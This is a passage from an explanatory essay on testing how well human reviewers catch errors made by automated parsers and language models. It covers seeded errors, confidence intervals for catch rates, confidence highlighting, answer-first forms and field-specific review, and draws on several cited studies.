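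The best reply comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to cases in which operators did find errors in automated systems, and try to explain when oversight works. In their account, the person needs four things:

- the power to change the outcome
- enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it
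- enough self-control to stay attentive and carry out a decision
- the intention to reduce the risk

An overseer with a broken stop button can't change the outcome. The Revlon approvers could have changed it and presumably meant well, but they didn't know that the form needed three entries. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander.

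This reply explains well why oversight works in some places and not in others, but an employer can't use it to determine whether its own clerks know enough or pay enough attention. The only way to find out is to measure what they catch, so in practice the employer still needs the evidence Green demands.

### Planting errors

Seeded errors provide that evidence directly, and airport security has used them for more than twenty years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the weapon or clears the bag, the software displays a message showing that the weapon was fictitious or that the screener missed it. The screener then inspects the real image. Because the software records every weapon it inserts, the airport can calculate what share its screeners found.

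The paper supplier could do the same by changing a correct order for 40 boxes to 400 before showing it to the clerk, then recording whether the clerk flags it. Unlike an approval rate or a count of complaints, the result doesn't depend on how many mistakes the parser makes that week.

Seeded errors measure only the catch rate. To measure false corrections, the supplier needs some orders that it knows are right. Two people could check a sample in advance, and the supplier could then count how many of those orders the clerks wrongly change.

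### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the clerks catch 42 of 60 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 42 ÷ 60 = 70%, but another 60 errors would probably have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate if someone repeated the test many times. With *p* for the estimate and *n* for the number of seeded errors, the simplest formula is

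*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 70% plus or minus about 12 points, or 58% to 82%. The table uses the Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples and gives about 57% to 80%.

| Seeded errors caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 42 of 60 | 70% | 57% to 80% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 210 of 300 | 70% | 65% to 75% |

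The wider the interval, the less precisely the supplier can estimate how many real errors got through. If clerks flagged 70 real errors last month and their catch rate is 70%, there were about 100 errors and they missed 30. If their catch rate is 80%, they missed about 18, and if it is 57%, they missed about 53.

A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If clerks miss a fraction *m* of errors, the chance that they catch 100 seeded errors in a row is (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is about 3%, so a perfect score on 100 errors is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%. For *n* errors with no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With 20 errors, the limit is about 14% (the approximation gives 15%).

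Small tests are particularly poor at showing whether a change has helped. Suppose clerks catch 70% of errors before the supplier redesigns the form and 48 of 60 (80%) afterwards. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 25.

These calculations treat each seeded error as a separate test. You learn little about the rest of the office if one clerk checks all 60 errors, or about other errors if 60 clerks all check the same one.

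### Realistic errors and safe removal

If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high. Screeners who see the same picture of a gun for months may learn to recognise the picture, and the supplier's clerks might learn that the planted error is always an extra zero.

Independent re-entry of a random sample of approved orders is a better source of realistic errors than the log of past corrections. The log contains only errors that somebody noticed, so a test built from it would leave out the ones that clerks always miss. Any mistakes found by re-entry are ones the clerks have already missed, so the test should include some of them.

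The supplier should also report a separate catch rate for each kind of error. In the emissions experiment, a test that used only altered digits would have hidden how often people accepted values that broke a rule. To get an overall rate, the supplier can weight each rate by how often the parser makes that kind of error. If 70% of its errors are wrong values, of which clerks catch 80%, and 30% are dropped details, of which they catch 20%, the overall rate is

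0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and the low-prevalence experiments suggest that clerks will then catch a larger share of them. If the parser gets 1% of orders wrong and the supplier alters another 1%, clerks see twice as many errors as usual. Planting fewer would reduce this effect but make the test longer. At 100 orders a day, altering 1% of orders already takes 60 working days to produce 60 planted errors.

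Finally, a seeded error must never reach the system that acts on the record. In the example where clerks caught 42 of 60 seeded errors, they approved 18 wrong orders. The software should keep the true record separately, restore it after the clerk decides, and hold the order if that fails. It must also hide the altered version from everyone else. In the hospitals that Zhou's group studied, a planted dose could have misled a nurse who read the note before the doctor signed it. If a system's supplier cannot rule this out, a simulation is safer, though less realistic.

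### Highlighting what the parser is unsure of

Many parsers can give a confidence score with each value. A form can highlight values with low scores so that the operator spends more time on them.

In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tested a spoken version of this idea, which could help blind users and people whose eyes are busy. Forty-eight sighted people recorded sentences, Google's software transcribed them, and a synthetic voice read each transcript back once. Participants then judged whether the transcript was right. The voice spoke at either its normal 200 words a minute or a slower 140, and each person tried four versions.

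| Read-back | Correct judgements | Average time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| All at normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| All slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Nowrin and Vertanen emphasise that slowing only the uncertain transcripts worked significantly better than slowing all of them. But most devices already use normal speed, and the five-point gain over that could have been due to chance (p = 0.1). The beep did not help.

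These percentages include correct transcripts that people rightly accepted, so they are not catch rates. When participants had to point out the errors, they located only 49% of them. They found 62% of missing words and 49% of replaced words, but just 2% of added words. The screen for marking errors showed every word of the original sentence, which may have reminded people of a word they hadn't heard but not of an extra one. Nowrin and Vertanen cite earlier research with similarly low rates, in which blind participants identified 42% of recognition errors and sighted participants 38%.

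The main danger of highlighting is that it misses errors that have high confidence scores. In a pilot, the confidence threshold picked out 85% of the transcripts that contained an error, along with 25% of those that didn't. The other 15% of faulty transcripts would have sounded just like correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 records were wrong, the same threshold would highlight about 280 records, including 42 or 43 of the wrong ones. Errors would be much easier to find among the highlighted records, because about 15% of them would be wrong, compared with 5% of all records. But seven or eight errors would remain among the 720 or so records that weren't highlighted.

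Whether highlighting helps overall depends on what operators do with those 720. Suppose they catch 70% of errors without any highlighting. With it, they catch 75% of the highlighted errors but relax on everything else and catch only 40% there. The overall rate is

0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 40% = 70%

The gain has disappeared, and the remaining errors are ones nobody has a reason to suspect. A test of highlighting should therefore include wrong values that are not highlighted and report their catch rate separately.

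Sterz and colleagues describe a related method, conformal prediction, in which software offers a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The software uses the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. In some tasks this has been more accurate than letting people choose from all the options. For the date 5/6, the software might offer both 5 June and 6 May, which would alert the clerk to an ambiguity that a single date hides. But the minimum probability holds only on average over all cases, so sets with one answer can be wrong more often than that average.

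### Answering first

A sign-off step can also make the operator think before accepting a suggestion, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait or ask for it. People were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that only explained the suggestions. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that chose a sign-off form by asking clerks which they liked could easily pick a less effective one.

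The method suits a form well, although nobody in that experiment compared a record with a document. The clerk could type the quantity from the email into a blank box, and the software could show the parser's quantity only if the two differed. This is independent re-entry for one field. It is also stronger evidence that the clerk checked the quantity than the gaze confirmation in the Düsseldorf simulation, since a clerk can't type "40" without having read or guessed it. To save time, the supplier could reserve this method for the few fields where an error would be expensive.

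### Linking each value to its source

A form can also link each value to the words it came from. If the clerk clicks on "400 boxes", the form highlights "40 boxes" in the email. This should save the clerk from searching, and the ballot experiments suggest that people check much better when they have something to compare the record with. But the benefit of the links themselves is still mostly an assumption.

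Links don't help with omissions such as the missing delivery hour, because there is no field to click on. Shading every part of the email that no field refers to might help. "Don't deliver before nine" would then be shaded, though so would a few greetings. The supplier could test this by planting omissions and comparing the catch rates with and without shading.

### Different checks for different fields

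If a parser makes most of its errors in certain kinds of field, people can concentrate on those. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) measured which kinds of field language models got wrong when they turned 49 ultrasound reports into structured records. The reports were about endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The team used small models so that it could run them on its own computer and protect patients' privacy. The table shows the best model's results.

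| Kind of field | Fields per report | Accuracy | Expected errors per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 | 97.3% | 0.05 |
| Numbers | 6 | 92.7% | 0.4 |
| Categories | 157 | 77.3% | 36 |
| Text | 19 | 80.0% | 4 |

Together, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 78%. Li and colleagues report 86%, so the error counts in the last column may be too high. The figure for dates comes from only 98 values, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 99%.

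Many of the errors in dates and numbers were mechanical, such as an incomplete measurement, and a simple rule could detect them. Errors in categories and text often came from negation or medical terminology and looked normal. Li and colleagues therefore propose that software check the dates and numbers, and that people review any that it flags, along with every category and text field.

The principle is sensible, but it would save almost no work here because only eight of the table's 184 fields are dates or numbers. The model also got fewer than 65% of fields right in a few reports, typically ones with an unusual layout or many negative findings. Li and colleagues warn that a reviewer used to occasional errors may not be prepared for a report in which a third of the values are wrong, though they did not test any reviewers.

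Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a system that decides for each field whether a reviewer needs to check it. Portugal received about 80,000 applications for grants towards energy-efficient home improvements, with an average of 11 documents each. GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice total, and the software compared them with what the applicant had entered. The reviewer saw "No Verification Needed" if the two matched and "Manual Check" if they didn't.

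Comparing GPT-4o's reading of an invoice with the applicant's figure is safer than asking a person to approve a parser's draft, because a misreading will usually disagree with the applicant's figure and go to a person. In a test on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, 88% of the outputs were accurate, and Marques and colleagues estimate that reviewers could skip about 76% of the manual checks. Reviewers became about 20% more productive.

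The serious failure is a real discrepancy that the system marks as a match. Marques and colleagues call this a "false positive" and describe it as rare, but the test covered about 35 fields per application, or 2.8 million fields for the whole programme. Even if the system wrongly cleared only one field in 1,000, reviewers would be told not to check about 2,800 discrepancies.

The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system came in. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers were making fewer mistakes. They may be right, but an applicant who receives too much money because nobody noticed a discrepancy has no reason to appeal. The programme could measure how often reviewers miss discrepancies by planting some in a few fields marked "No Verification Needed" and counting how many they notice.

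### From measured rates to a decision

Suppose a clinic wants to use Li's model to fill a research database instead of having a research assistant type the records from the reports. In Li's study, the assistant got 1.6% of fields wrong, so the clinic decides that reviewed records should have an error rate no higher than that.

The clinic plants 60 errors in test copies of its records, and reviewers catch 42. They also introduce errors into 1% of the values known to be correct. For simplicity, we assume that these rates apply to every kind of field and that reviewers repair every error they catch. The residual-error formula then gives the following results.

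| Kind of field | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Range if the catch rate is between 80% and 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% to 2.1% |
| Numbers | 7.3% | 3.1% | 2.4% to 4.1% |
| Categories | 22.7% | 7.6% | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| Text | 20.0% | 6.8% | 4.8% to 9.4% |

The assistant should enter categories and text from the report without seeing the model's draft. Review removes about two-thirds of the errors in these fields, but roughly 5% of the values would still be wrong even at the top of the range for the catch rate. Reviewers would have to catch about 96% of the wrong categories to match the assistant's accuracy. Testing with more seeded errors would narrow the range but wouldn't change the decision.

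After review, dates are about as accurate as the assistant's work, and numbers are somewhat less accurate. But the assistant has to read the whole report anyway, so they can also enter these eight fields, and software can compare their entries with the model's. At the measured rates, the model would cause a mismatch in about one report in two, so this second check would add little work.

The comparison would miss any mistake that the assistant and the model both made. The assistant sometimes failed to split a three-dimensional measurement across its three fields, and the model also left some measurements incomplete. The clinic should therefore block any record that has only one or two of the three dimensions until someone fills in the rest or confirms that the report doesn't give them.

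A better model could change the decision for categories. If it got only 2% of them wrong and the other rates stayed the same, 1.6% would be wrong after review, which equals the assistant's error rate. But reviewers might catch fewer errors when errors are rare. If the catch rate fell to 40%, 2.2% would be wrong after review, slightly more than the 2% without it. Before letting anyone stop typing, the clinic would need to test reviewers on a new set of planted errors based on the new model's mistakes.
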